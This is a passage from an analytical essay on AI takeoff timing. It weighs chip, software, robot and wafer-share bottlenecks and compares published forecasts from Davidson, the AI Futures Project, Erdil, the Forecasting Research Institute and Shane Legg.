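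Chip improvement has the largest effect on the amount of hardware, while software matters most for what AI can do with it. This is a strong reason to ask whether a forecaster uses "takeoff" to mean growth in hardware or in what AI can do. The order of the middle rows depends on the values chosen, since doubling wafer output every year assumes much faster growth than anything the chip industry has planned.

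The table also overstates the effect of steps that can't start yet, because a step's starting date can matter as much as its eventual growth rate. If robots took ten years to start doubling wafer output annually, they would bring the thousandfold increase in compute forward by 2.4 years instead of 7.8. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement only after five years, the increase would take 10.5 years instead of 8.4.

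### How poorly each step is known

Ranking the steps by how little researchers know about them gives a different order, starting with the least certain:

1. **Robots.** Estimates of how fast an automated economy could double cover industry as a whole. Nobody has a comparable estimate for EUV machines, and no robot has yet shown that it can build or repair one.
2. **Software.** Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and the published data can't show whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty with records they already have.
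3. **Chip improvement.** By the earlier estimates, r was about 5 in the past but only between 1 and 3 for the latest manufacturing process. AI's effect on circuit design is becoming easier to measure, but its effect on new processes is not.
4. **AI's share of wafers.** Outsiders have to estimate it from chip sales, but TSMC knows how many wafers it makes for each customer.
5. **Wafer growth over the next two or three years.** Orders for EUV machines and fabs under construction leave little room for surprise, although AI's contribution is still a guess.

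The wafer share deserves more attention because it could change the date of a thousandfold increase in compute by almost five years, and TSMC could largely settle today's figure by publishing its records. What robots can do in chipmaking affects that date more, but finding out will take years of trials.

### What the published forecasts date

Published forecasts can seem to disagree by decades because they date different events. In a 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

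Those figures assumed that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With a requirement of 10^31, Davidson gave about a 40 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and a 70 percent chance of one shorter than three years. His model also assumed that new hardware takes about a year to roll out, averaged over improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. A longer delay would make software more important.

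Davidson's later work is somewhat less confident about software and more explicit about the economy. In 2023, he put the chance that software progress could keep accelerating without more chips at about 65 percent, and the 2025 Forethought paper he co-wrote put it at 50 percent. In the simulations described earlier, from his 2026 model with three economists, economic growth reaches a singularity after 6 to 16 years. The 2023 transition ends with a different event, so these longer times don't mean that Davidson now expects AI to improve more slowly.

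The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) includes a simple way to make this estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guesses that AI now makes software engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast today, it would take 33 months.

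The update also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because its model now includes the time it takes to train new models with better algorithms. It measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out AI's help with chips, and one of the forecasters thinks including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. That fits the calculation above, in which faster chip improvement matters most when software improves slowly. All the project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

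Ege Erdil's case for long timescales started from a median of about 20 years for the automation of remote work, and he now gives 2040 as his median for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of two or three, which is a much smaller disagreement than their median dates suggest.

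The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from a larger panel. Panelists estimated when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, under a demanding definition. The AI must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

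The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the event doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the median answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, and lowers the experts' conditional 25 percent chance by 2039 to about 20 percent.

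The panel's forecasts may well be too slow. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public. This is good evidence against the panel's near-term forecasts and weaker evidence against the 2050 date, since the most difficult occupations may take much longer to automate than software.

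In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. His forecast and the panel's can both be reasonable, because matching typical human ability is much easier than outperforming nine in ten professionals in every office occupation.

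### Early AI and slow industry

These dates are for when AI will reach a given level of ability, which it can do on a single company's chips. An industrial takeoff depends on how many chips, fabs and robots the world has, and the dates don't cover when there will be many more of them.

By Erdil's figures, Nvidia's data center chips had the computing power of about 4 million human brains at the end of 2024. If that capacity tripled in 2025 and grew 2.7-fold in 2026, it would now equal about 30 million brains. At that scale, AI that matched human experts but needed as much computing power as a brain could transform research while doing only a small part of the world's work. A thousandfold increase in compute would raise the number to about 30 billion, more than three times the human population. Software that reduced the computing power each AI needs would make that number possible sooner.

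Minimal AGI could therefore arrive before 2028 and full AGI in the early 2030s, even if compute takes until 2036 or 2041 to grow a thousandfold. The 2036 and 2041 dates come from the first row of the first table, counting from the end of 2026. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer likewise writes that slow growth in chip output doesn't rule out a takeoff of under a year through better algorithms.

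But the earlier capable AI arrives, the less reliable today's growth rates are for predicting the years that follow. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could then double about once a year. Suppose this speedup reached chipmaking only partly and late, so that compute grew 1.61-fold a year until the end of 2032 and wafer output doubled every year after that. With AI's share of wafers constant, the thousandfold increase would come in late 2036 instead of mid-2041. If full AGI arrived in 2031, industry would still need more than five years to catch up. The delay would last decades only if very capable AI worked on mirrors, fabs and robots for many years without speeding up their production much.
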